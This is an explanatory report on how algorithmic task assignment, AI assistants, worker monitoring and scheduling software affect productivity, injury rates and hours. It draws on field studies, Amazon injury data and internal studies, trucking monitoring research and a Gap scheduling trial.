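Software that assigns tasks could raise output by matching tasks to people better, or by changing how people feel about the tasks they get. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, isolated the second effect. In a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, half of the workers received their pick lists from a machine and the other half from a person who, according to Olin Business School, was secretly following the same algorithm.

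Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that workers who received their pick lists from a machine rather than a person were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient and thought the assignments fairer. The same algorithm produced everyone's lists, so better matching or shorter routes can't explain the gain. The workers must have changed how they worked, most likely by picking faster. The study therefore doesn't support a vendor's claim that its algorithm plans work well.

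An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency changed who got which task, and on-time completion fell. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 95 legal analysts who processed 1,405 cases against companies in the second half of 2023. Some analysts, chosen at random, received their cases from an algorithm that took account of complexity, deadlines and expected processing times. Managers continued to assign cases to the rest. About 40% of the manager-assigned cases were finished on time, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts under the algorithm.

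The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. They also knew which analysts wrote well and which were reliable near a deadline, information that the agency's data didn't include. The algorithm also spread the work more evenly, which is fairer in one sense but gives more work to slow analysts. The test conditions were difficult for the algorithm, because the agency had just brought in dozens of temporary staff and ran the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that a system might do better if managers could override its suggestions.

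The same experiment randomly added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. This was the cheaper and less intrusive of the two changes, and the only one that worked. Neither change affected fines or appeals, so there is no sign that analysts finished more cases by doing them worse.

### Advice for call agents, and the gap between novices and experts

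*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an AI assistant that a firm introduced in stages among 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

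Novices gained much more than experts. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the largest gains in the later version at up to 30%, again among less experienced agents. Newcomers apparently picked up the habits of good agents from the assistant, which leaves good agents little to learn from it. An employer with mostly experienced staff can therefore expect much less than 15%.

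Novices don't always gain most, because some software takes over the easy work instead of supplying answers they don't know. The same review describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers before a person took over. Skilled agents benefited more, and less skilled agents became slower, because the remaining customers were harder to deal with.

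The first draft of the call-agent study dates from April 2023, so the assistant it studied was much weaker than current models. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer randomised trial in Alibaba's customer service, found shorter chats and higher customer ratings but no fall in repeat contacts, which suggests that customers' problems were solved no more often. The trial also found signs that the tool might disrupt the work of the best agents.

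### AI in the manager's role

*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a 2021 field experiment, separated the effect of the feedback's quality from the effect of knowing that it came from AI. Better feedback from AI raised employees' output, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered it. Employers can't reliably avoid that loss by hiding the source, because workers may find out and some laws require disclosure.

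The experiments by Margalit and Raviv and by Dong and colleagues left it unclear whether an AI manager motivates people less than a human one. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that some earlier studies found higher productivity under AI, particularly when workers expected a human manager to be biased. Its own participants accepted lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation. This may be good for output per dollar, but it isn't evidence that workers benefit.

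The warehouse result fits the idea that workers respond well to a machine they consider impartial. They might not respond as well to one that issues warnings, because a warning is more likely than a pick list to lead to dismissal.

### Why the results differ

The explanation that best fits the field studies is that monitoring helps when it reveals harmful behavior that workers could previously hide. It did this in the restaurants and minibuses, and in the hospitals, where nobody had been able to count how often staff skipped hand-cleaning. In the phone factory, workers were hiding useful practices, and output rose when they could hide them better. This suggests that monitoring adds least where the employer can already count the output, as in a warehouse with scanners. But the explanation comes partly from these same studies, so it needs testing on new ones.

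A second possibility is that monitoring works when only one dimension of a job matters. Hand hygiene fits this explanation, and so does the failure of the Peruvian algorithm, which could not measure an analyst's writing or judgment. Restaurants don't fit, because serving involves far more than not stealing, but tips rewarded the part of the work that the software didn't track. Monitoring one dimension seems safest when something else protects the others, whether customers, pay or a supervisor who still looks at the whole job.

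Tracking can work without tying pay to the measured result. The hospital programme relied on tracking alone, as far as the published accounts show, and Siegel and colleagues found almost the same correlation between monitoring and performance whether workers had a performance target (−0.01) or not (−0.02). Pay does seem to influence where people redirect effort they withdraw from something else. A server on a flat wage who stopped stealing would have had less reason to sell more desserts.

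The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the purpose of monitoring improves performance. The Upwork trial directly supports giving an explanation. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring without a stated purpose had a correlation of −0.07 with performance, compared with 0.05 for monitoring meant to assess performance. Siegel and colleagues found the reverse order, with 0.03 for no stated purpose and −0.04 for a performance purpose. The differences in both meta-analyses are too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for explanations rests mostly on one trial. That trial may be enough to justify giving an explanation, since doing so takes an employer almost no effort.

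### How to read a claimed gain

A gain in productivity can mean that each unit of effort produces more, or that people put in more effort. Total output is the product of three things:

output = (output per unit of effort) × (effort per hour) × (hours)

In an invented example, a warehouse picker walks 10 metres for each item and picks 100 items an hour, so she walks 1,000 metres an hour. After the warehouse introduces new software, she picks 112. If better routes have cut the distance to 9 metres an item, she walks 1,008 metres, and nearly all of the gain came from the routes. If the distance is still 10 metres, she walks 1,120 metres, and the gain came from her walking more. She lifts 12% more items an hour in both cases, so the job is more physically demanding even with better routes.

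The field studies differ a good deal on this point, and only some of their gains resemble the better routes.

| Setting | Reported gain | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Revenue up about 7% | More selling effort, and perhaps money that servers no longer pocketed |
| Minibuses | Profit up almost 14% | Less damage to vehicles, with drivers working about 10% longer |
| Hospitals | More frequent hand-cleaning | More effort on one task |
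| Phone factory | Output up 7% to 11.5% behind curtains | Better methods that workers already knew |
| Alibaba warehouse | Efficiency up about 16% to 18% | Faster work on lists from the same algorithm |
| Customer support | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Faster and better answers, mainly from novices |

All of these count as gains in an employer's accounts. They are very different for a worker or a safety inspector, because the harmful effects of extra effort, such as injuries, strain and resignations, appear later and in other records. The following questions help to tell them apart.

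1. What exactly went up? Revenue, profit, tasks completed and output per hour can move in different directions, as they did in the minibuses. Recorded output can also rise because less of it goes missing.
2. Did hours change? The calculation should include unpaid time, skipped breaks and work done before logging in.
3. Did the work itself get easier? Shorter routes, fewer steps or quicker access to an answer point to efficiency. If the tasks and tools stayed the same and only the tracking is new, the likely source is effort.
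4. Is there a direct sign of effort? Distance walked, items lifted, pauses between tasks and workers' own ratings of exertion are all better than guessing from output.
5. Did uncounted work suffer, or did people game the count? Keystroke counts deserve particular suspicion, since Ravid describes employees who tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book.
6. Who gained? An average of 15% may consist of 30% for newcomers and nothing for everyone else, and it will shrink as the newcomers learn the job.
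7. How long did the gain last, and what happened if the employer switched the system off? In the hospitals, the answer changed after the twentieth month.
8. What was the alternative? A suggested date or a clear explanation may achieve as much as a tracker, and the gain from the tracker should be net of what the software and the supervision cost.

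## Effects on injury rates

A picker who handles more items an hour also lifts more, even if software has shortened her routes. Amazon says that strains and sprains from lifting, reaching and repeating the same motion make up more than half of its recordable injuries, so faster work could well hurt more people. But monitoring can also prevent injuries, for example by alerting a driver who is falling asleep. It is hard to tell whether a system causes or prevents injuries overall, partly because some ways of calculating an injury rate make a more dangerous job look safer.

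### Counting injuries

American employers must log a work-related injury or illness if it causes death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, or if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid. Regulators call these cases recordable. The recordable injury rate adjusts their number for the size of the workforce:

rate = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

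The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A firm with 100 cases in 2 million hours has a rate of 100 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 10, or ten injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Dividing by hours prevents a firm with many part-timers from looking safer than it is. But it also means that the rate doesn't rise when people work longer hours at the same hourly risk, even though someone who goes from 40 to 60 hours a week will get hurt 50% more often in a year.

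Dividing injuries by output instead of hours worked can reverse the result. Suppose pickers in a warehouse each handle 100 items an hour and suffer 10 injuries in 200,000 hours. The company installs a pace tracker, and output per hour rises by 20% while injuries per hour rise by 10%. The recordable rate (injuries per 200,000 hours) rises from 10 to 11. But in those hours the pickers now handle 24 million items instead of 20 million, so the company can truthfully report that injuries per million items fell by about 8%, from 0.50 to 0.46.

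The raw number of injuries can be misleading in the same way. If orders stay at 20 million items, the faster warehouse needs only about 83 full-time pickers instead of 100 and will have about nine injuries a year. That is one fewer than before, but each remaining picker faces a higher risk. An inspector should therefore ask for both the injury rate per hour worked and the pace of work.

### What the logs leave out

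Employers keep their own injury logs, so a low rate can mean that a site is safe or that it records few of its injuries. The most detailed account of this problem is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), which Bernie Sanders then chaired. It describes an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, at an Amazon warehouse in Texas, where the company had classed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. At a warehouse in New York, OSHA found 11 injuries missing from the log in a month and a half.

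Amazon replied that OSHA had found only small clerical errors, and that counting every injury is misleading because the law doesn't require employers to record cases that need only first aid. The law does exempt those cases, so the 7% figure proves little unless we know what the other injuries were. The 11 missing cases are better evidence because OSHA judged that each needed more than first aid, but they come from one building. The committee's staff also counted record-keeping violations at 20 or more Amazon sites since 2022.

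Company practice can keep a case out of the injury log without anyone falsifying it. Many Amazon warehouses have first-aid clinics. Safety staff told the committee that managers pressed them to treat people on site, because a visit to an outside doctor tends to make an injury recordable. A 2022 training slide appears to recommend limiting an injured worker's light duty to the day of the injury, which doesn't by itself make the case recordable. Amazon denies using its clinics to delay outside treatment or hide injuries.

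Workers underreport injuries too. If a system penalises slow work, an injured picker may keep working rather than explain why her rate has dropped, so monitoring could increase injuries while reducing the number reported.

### Amazon compared with other warehouses

Amazon is the most studied case because it is the largest warehouse employer in the United States and tracks individual workers more closely than most of its competitors. The most complete evidence is the injury logs that companies send to OSHA. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) analyses the logs for 2024. The center works with three unions and wants Amazon's staff to unionise, but its data come from Amazon and its competitors. Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. The rates for injuries that led to time off or lighter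 duties, which the center calls serious, were 5.9 and 3.0. The Senate staff made a similar comparison for 2017 to 2023 and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees. Their average injury rate in 2023 was 5.4, compared with 6.5 at Amazon and 4.8 across all warehouses. The committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses were that big, and that Amazon employed nearly 80% of the people in the category, so it was largely comparing itself with itself. Amazon answers that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The two claims about size can both be true, because a few huge sites can pull up an average. Amazon is right that size might affect injury rates, but testing this fairly would require a comparison with other companies' large warehouses,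 not an average that consists mostly of Amazon.

In its reply, Amazon also cited its courier operations, which had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. This is relevant to the company's overall record but is little evidence about injuries among pickers and packers.

Nearly all of the gap in injury rates between Amazon's warehouses and the others comes from light-duty cases, in which an injured worker stays at work but does something easier. In 2024 Amazon had about 4.9 light-duty cases per 100 workers and the others about 1.5. Amazon had fewer injuries that led to time off, about 1.0 per 100 workers against 1.5. It may injure many more people and keep most of them at work, or its competitors may record fewer of their minor strains. When the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, found a similar gap in the 2023 figures, an Amazon representative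 told The Nation (2024) that the categories are subjective and that competitors report under different codes. That may explain part of the gap, but the reporting differences would have to be large to explain all of it, since Amazon's light-duty rate is more than three times as high.

Light duty also changes how Amazon's progress looks over time. The union-backed analysis gives these rates for all of Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites:

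| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led to time off | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Led to light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All recordable (from unrounded figures) | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The rate of injuries with time off fell by more than half, the improvement that Amazon stresses. But the combined rate for the first two rows fell by only 5%, from 5.9 to 5.7, so most of the improvement reflects injured people doing light work instead of staying at home. That can be good for them, because they keep earning. The combined number of days off and days on light duty fell by about 13% per worker, so injuries may also have become somewhat less severe. The combined injury rate is a much better measure of whether the work became safer than the lost-time rate.

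The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Amazon measures from 2019, when its warehouse injury rate was 9.0, up sharply from 2017. The Strategic Organizing Center measures from 2020, when the rate was unusually low during the pandemic, so it finds a fall of just 10% by 2024.

Amazon's newest figures, published in March 2026, are more favourable to the company. The recordable rate in its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, to 39% below its 2019 level, while the lost-time rate didn't change. Applied to the earlier figures, these percentages imply a recordable rate of roughly 5.2 to 5.5 in 2025. That is about a quarter below the rate in 2017, which is probably the fairest starting point of the three, but well above the 2024 rate of 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its overall rate from 6.6 to 3.3 by 2025, but these figures imply it was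 about 5.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of algorithmic management, because Amazon differs from other warehouse companies in its products, robots, staff turnover and delivery promises as well as in its software. The logs show that people in its warehouses have more recorded injuries, but researchers need other evidence to find out why.

### What workers report

For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites between April and August 2023. They recruited workers through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the company's workforce by gender, race and ethnicity. 41% of respondents said they had been injured on the job at Amazon.

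This figure covers a worker's whole time at the company, so it can't be compared with an annual rate. Gutelius and Pinto therefore also looked at workers who had been there for a year or less. Of these, 32% reported an injury, compared with Amazon's official rate of 6.7 per 100. Some of the reported injuries would not belong in an injury log, because 27% of injured workers reported a bruise and 20% a cut, and many such injuries need only first aid. People who have been hurt may also be more likely to click on an advertisement for a survey about their employer. Amazon dismissed the work in the press as a social-media survey rather than a study. But about a third of the injured workers had not reported their injury to anyone, and a quarter of those said they feared negative consequences, so under-reporting probably accounts for some of the gap.

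The survey also links injuries to pace. Among workers who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% had been injured, compared with 26% of those who never felt it. Injuries were more common among people who had trouble taking breaks (47%) than among those who could take them when needed (36%). But injuries can also increase the pressure workers feel, because someone with a bad shoulder will find the same quota harder to meet. The main results cover only current employees, so they miss people who left because of an injury. Of 307 former workers who had quit, 12% gave injury or ill health from the job as the main reason.

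Alexander Hertel-Fernandez looked beyond Amazon in a 2024 national survey for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Estimating the Prevalence of Automated Management and Surveillance Technologies at Work and Their Impact on Workers' Well-Being*. Workers who reported more intensive productivity monitoring were more likely to say that they had to work at unsafe speeds and that they had been injured. The pattern is therefore less likely to be unique to one company. A one-time survey can't show whether monitoring causes injuries, because employers may monitor most closely in jobs that are already dangerous. Comparing workers within one occupation reduces that problem, but an injured worker may still notice and remember monitoring that an uninjured colleague ignores.

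### Amazon's internal studies

Employers have the best data on pace and injuries because they can match each worker's scans and warnings to injury records. The Senate investigation is valuable mainly because it obtained parts of several internal Amazon studies of this kind. Its account is incomplete and partisan, since the committee received only eight internal documents on the subject and its staff wrote the report to support new legislation. The documents still contain more specific evidence than any outside survey.

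The largest study, Project Soteria, began in 2020, after injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. It analysed records of about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible explanations, including discipline. Amazon normally sends automatic warnings to the slowest 5% of workers in some roles, a relative quota like the one in the pace-tracker example, but it had paused these warnings in March 2020. It had also stopped monitoring work rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off.

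The Soteria team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. It asked to keep the pause, but senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without reducing productivity or delaying deliveries. Amazon lowered the threshold for warnings to the slowest 3% in October 2020, but later returned it to 5%.

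The pandemic weakens this evidence because demand, staffing, spacing between workers and willingness to visit a clinic all changed within weeks, an extreme case of the bundling problem. The doubling after a warning also has another possible explanation. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury.

In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI found that faster workers were hurt less, with people who averaged 250 items an hour having nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slow workers might be inherently more likely to get hurt. Amazon relies on this review when it calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the document.

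Core AI's comparison doesn't show what happens to a given worker when her employer makes her go faster, which is what matters for judging a quota. Fast workers may be younger, fitter or more experienced, and a person who is already injured will be slow. Core AI couldn't follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates they were supposed to reach. It acknowledged in its paper that people with high targets might rush and get hurt more often. The quota could therefore be harmful even if Core AI's result is correct.

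Project Elderwand, a smaller study of pickers at robotic sites, estimated a safe limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average was 2,398. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1%. The number of items would fall by exactly the same percentage, so the team apparently assumed that risk is proportional to repetitions. The same document puts the rise in injury risk at 0.7% to 0.9% for each extra 100 items per shift. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce risk by only about 4%. Both figures imply that the limit would reduce risk, but a regulator should be careful about citing 19.1%.

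Amazon tested software that would make pickers pause if they went too fast, but the test can't show whether slowing them down would reduce injuries. Amazon says it showed that forced breaks were ineffective, but a company witness explained that the tool had been unable to enforce the limit, and the planning document included a warning that the test would be too small to detect an effect on injuries.

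Only one internal trial changed the job itself. At a warehouse in Washington state between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different task, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. Their picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, then rose above 300. A few months at one site is very little evidence, but it suggests that making the work less repetitive might reduce output less than managers feared.

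Amazon's broader reply is that injuries have fallen while deliveries have become faster. It credits the speed to keeping goods closer to customers and removing steps, rather than to pushing people harder. This is a good reason not to infer dangerous work from next-day delivery, but it doesn't show how fast individual pickers work, which could rise or fall as the network improves.

Amazon also cites a ruling by a Washington state judge, who heard six weeks of testimony and overturned safety citations against the company, finding that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. An appeal body upheld the decision. The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard both sides' experts, whereas the Senate staff worked largely from workers' accounts and the few documents they had. But the ruling covers only particular warehouses, and the state's failure to prove its case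 there doesn't show that pace has no effect on injuries.

### Robots, and what they do to pace

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry shelves to pickers who stand at workstations. The pickers walk less and no longer push heavy carts, which removes some of the dangerous work. But they repeat the same reach all day, and the machines set their pace, often bringing the next shelf as soon as they have finished with the last one.

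Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses and found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones, as reported in Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

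Whether total injuries rise depends on what share were severe to begin with. In a hypothetical warehouse with 10 severe and 90 minor injuries a year, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones would result in 6 severe and about 159 minor injuries, a 65% increase in the total. The total would fall only if severe injuries had made up more than about two-thirds of the original number. A single rate of recordable injuries is therefore a poor measure of how automation affects safety, because it counts a broken leg and a strained wrist equally.

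This helps explain an older dispute over injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses. OnLabor cites a calculation by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than non-robotic ones. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower recordable and lost-time injury rates in 2022. The claims cover different years, and neither accounts for differences in what the buildings handle. The Center also counts every strain that led to light duty as serious, while the robot study would probably class many of these as minor.

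The increase in minor injuries could come from the machines or from the speed at which people have to work with them. Burtch and colleagues found in monthly records that sprains and strains rose during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, according to Gutelius and Pinto's account of an early version of the study. The robots don't change in those periods, so the machinery alone can't explain the rise. The researchers attribute it to less varied tasks and a faster pace. Longer shifts and temporary staff might also contribute.

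The union-backed figures show a similar peak, with 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in 2024, up from 770 the week before. Those are counts, which would rise if more people worked longer hours, even if the risk per hour worked stayed the same. The Senate committee's interim report is more useful because it found in Amazon's own records that injury rates were also highest in these weeks.

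### Logging devices in trucks

Trucking offers a cleaner test of monitoring because the law imposed it on firms that had not chosen it. American rules limit how long truckers may drive before they rest. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify, but from December 2017 most had to record them with an electronic device connected to the engine. Many large carriers already had these devices, so the law mainly affected small ones, and researchers could compare the two groups.

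In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the US rule requiring truckers to record their driving hours electronically. Compliance with the limits on hours improved markedly, especially among small carriers, but accidents did not fall. Small carriers also received more citations for speeding and other unsafe driving, apparently because drivers who could no longer exceed the limits tried to cover the same distance in less time. Many truckers are paid by the mile, so obeying the limits reduced their income unless they drove faster.

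Small carriers may have differed from large ones in other ways in 2018, when demand for freight was high. But the study measured both compliance and the harm the device was supposed to prevent, and only compliance improved. Compliance data alone would have made the policy look successful.

The American device restricted hours but did not change the pay system. The Nairobi minibus owners, by contrast, lowered their revenue targets once they could see the tracking data.

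### Cameras and fatigue alerts

Systems that detect dangerous acts directly have a better record. In *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (2011), Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski studied two trucking companies that fitted cameras triggered by events such as hard braking. Managers reviewed the recordings and coached the drivers. Both companies had substantially fewer risky events per mile than in an initial period when the cameras recorded but nobody gave feedback.

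Coaching appears to reduce risky driving more than the monitoring device itself does. *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System (IVMS) to Reduce Risky Driving Behaviors in Commercial Drivers* (Jennifer Bell and colleagues, 2017) compared drivers who got only a warning light in the cab with drivers who also got coaching from a supervisor, and with a control group that got no feedback. Risky driving fell significantly in the group with coaching, but the warning light alone did no better than no feedback.

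An alarm can reduce drowsy driving even without a supervisor. *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue in Real-World Commercial Transport Operations* (Michael Fitzharris and colleagues, 2017) studied a camera system that tracks a driver's eyes. Fatigue events became much rarer when the system sounded an alarm, and rarer still when it also notified the company. The alarm's effect makes sense, since a driver who is falling asleep doesn't know it and has good reason to want to be woken.

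These studies measured risky events rather than injuries. Crashes are too rare for most trials to detect a change, and drivers might learn to avoid whatever triggers the camera without driving more safely overall. All three studies predate current camera software, which can recognise far more behaviours. Amazon says the cameras now in its branded delivery vans give drivers tips at delivery stops and notify their employer if unsafe behaviour continues, but the company's safety update includes no crash results for these vans.

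### When monitoring protects and when it endangers

Monitoring tends to protect workers when it detects a hazard and they can respond without losing pay or risking a warning. A fatigue alarm can detect that a driver is falling asleep, but he must also be able to stop and rest. If the same company penalises late deliveries, the alarm will wake him, but he will have to keep driving to meet the schedule. The trucking evidence suggests that output targets can undo a safety rule even when the monitoring works perfectly.

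Monitoring is most likely to endanger workers when it measures speed, triggers discipline for slowness and applies to work that strains the body. No published study has randomised such a system and counted injuries over several years, so the size of the effect remains unknown. The evidence for an effect comes from the known risks of repetitive lifting, injury data from busy periods, worker surveys and parts of Amazon's internal research. Each has weaknesses, but they support the same conclusion often enough that an employer who installs a quota should have to check for harm. Some American states have passed warehouse quota laws based on roughly this premise.

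The hardware often does little to determine whether a system protects workers or pushes them to work faster. A supervisor can use a scanner's count of 1,940 picks to stop a worker who has reached the day's safe limit, or to identify her as behind. When a company describes a system as a safety tool, a works council or an inspector can ask whether its data also feed into performance scores, and whether the target falls when the system signals someone to slow down.

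Checking for harm afterwards requires data on injuries per hour worked. Injuries that lead to time off or light duty should be counted together, and first-aid visits listed separately, so that a change in treatment isn't mistaken for a change in safety. The figures should be weekly and shown alongside the actual pace, the target and the number of warnings. A large employer could also suspend automatic warnings for six months at randomly chosen warehouses. Random selection would avoid the problem with the pandemic period, when other changes could also have affected injuries, and the trial would cost little compared with the number of injuries at stake. Follow-up would have to continue well beyond the six months because musculoskeletal disorders can take longer than that to appear.

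## Scheduling software, unstable hours and turnover

Some workers leave a job because they can't plan around its hours. Short notice is normal in American shops, restaurants, hotels and warehouses. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which 59% of workers regularly got their schedule less than two weeks ahead. In the month before the survey, employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63% of workers and cancelled a shift for 15%. In the same month, 26% had worked an on-call shift, for which a worker keeps the time free and learns only a few hours beforehand whether to come in. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers recruited respondents through social-media advertisements. Not all of these schedules came from software.

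### From a sales forecast to a shift

Scheduling software starts from a forecast. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure in retail. To plan week 20, for example, a company takes a store's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year and adjusts them for the weather and the trend in the business. A second formula converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to when they have said they can work.

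An invented example shows how this produces awkward hours. A shop forecasts its customers for each quarter-hour, and one employee can serve six in that time, so it needs four people when it expects 24 customers. Suppose it needs four people from noon to 2, two from 2 to 5, and four from 5 to 7. The cheapest plan is to have two people work all seven hours and use four two-hour shifts to cover the busy periods, for 22 paid hours. Two people could also cover the four short shifts by each working a split shift, with three unpaid hours in the middle.

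If the employer bans split shifts and sets a minimum shift of four hours, the cheapest plan is to have four people work from noon to 7, which takes 28 paid hours. The shop pays for 27% more labour to meet the same forecast, but nobody travels to work for a two-hour shift. The six extra paid hours fall in quiet periods, when the extra people can restock shelves.

The software can revise the plan during the day. If only 18 customers arrive each quarter-hour at lunchtime, three people are enough, and the program may suggest sending the fourth home. Whether it does depends on the quantity it minimises, which in simplified form is:

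cost = wages + penalty for customers not served + penalty for changing published shifts

If the penalty for changing a shift is zero, the software will change a worker's shift to save a few dollars. If the penalty is $30 and sending her home would save $20, it won't. Vendors know about this problem. Timefold's *Real-time planning*, a guide for users of its scheduling software, covers how to replan shifts when someone falls ill or demand rises, and how to keep the disruption small.

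### Which parts an employer can change

Most of the instability that workers complain about corresponds to a setting or a rule that the employer controls.

| What the worker experiences | What the employer can change |
|---|---|
| Short notice | How far ahead stores must publish schedules |
| On-call shifts | Whether the software accepts tentative shifts |
| Cancelled or shortened shifts | The penalty for changing a published shift |
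| Very short or split shifts | The minimum shift length and the longest unpaid gap |
| Closing the store and opening it the next morning | The minimum rest between shifts |
| Hours that vary from week to week | A guaranteed minimum, and whether managers can reuse last week's schedule |

In 2015 the clothing retailer Gap decided to end on-call shifts in all its American stores and changed its software so that managers couldn't schedule them, which stopped the practice immediately. Gap also told stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead, but this depended on the managers. Among the stores that Williams and colleagues studied, three that kept changing managers mostly failed to comply, while the others published 90% of their schedules on time.

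At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, although employers often say that unpredictable customers make unstable hours unavoidable. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to add 100 to 150 hours of work at four days' notice because executives were coming to visit. Better scheduling software would not have helped either manager much. Some of the other 70% is still unavoidable, because it includes changes caused by staff calling in sick.

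### What steadier hours did at Gap

Williams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 28 Gap stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas from November 2015 to August 2016. They assigned 25 of the stores by lottery and put the other three, which had already piloted the changes, in the treatment group. This left 19 stores that made the changes and nine that served as the comparison.

The 19 stores adopted standard start and end times, tried to give each person the same shifts every week, and let staff swap shifts through an app. Managers also offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week, and 13 of the stores received extra staff at busy times. Managers often had to override the scheduling software to do this, because it made it hard to copy one week's schedule to the next.

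According to the 2018 report, median sales rose by 7%. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gives smaller figures. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The journal's estimate is safer to cite because it counts every store assigned to the changes, however fully its manager carried them out. The effect is still large for such a modest change in schedules. Staff started or finished at least 15 minutes off schedule in 41% of shifts in weeks with the new practices, compared with 46% in other weeks.

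The trial can't show which of the five changes mattered. The extra staff seem unlikely to explain the higher sales, since they cost only about $31,200 and total labour fell. Managers suggested that sales rose because people who worked regular shifts knew where the stock was and arrived on time more often.

Staff gained less than you would expect from the sales figures. About a third of the productivity gain came from using less labour, and at the peak of the trial, people in the 19 stores worked about an hour and a half less per week than those in the comparison stores. Around half of the part-timers in each group wanted more hours. The 77 people with the soft guarantee did benefit, as their average week rose from 21 to 26 hours.

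Overall retention didn't change, though the trial may have been too short to affect it. A preliminary analysis found that the people who quit had worked there an average of 10.8 months less than before, so the stores seem to have kept more of their experienced staff. The trial couldn't measure the effect of two weeks' notice or of ending on-call shifts, because Gap had also introduced both in the comparison stores.

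### Same-day changes in restaurants

Short notice may reduce output only when it is extreme. *Call to Duty* (Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, 2021) analysed 1.4 million transactions at 25 restaurants of an American chain. Servers given short notice of a shift, mostly two days, sold as much as usual. When managers changed the schedule on the day of the shift, productivity fell by 4.4%, possibly because servers made less effort to suggest extra dishes and drinks. According to the journal publisher's summary, *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (INFORMS, 2021), managers had asked these servers to stay longer, so tiredness at the end of a long shift could explain part of the drop.

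Kamalahmadi and colleagues built the 4.4% loss into a model of the chain's staffing. They calculated that the chain could raise expected profit by up to 1% by scheduling more servers in advance and relying less on same-day changes. Some just-in-time scheduling was still profitable in the model, so the result doesn't support abandoning it. The finding that two days' notice is harmless applies only to sales, and a server with a small child may sell just as much on two days' notice but still look for another job.

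### Unstable hours and quitting

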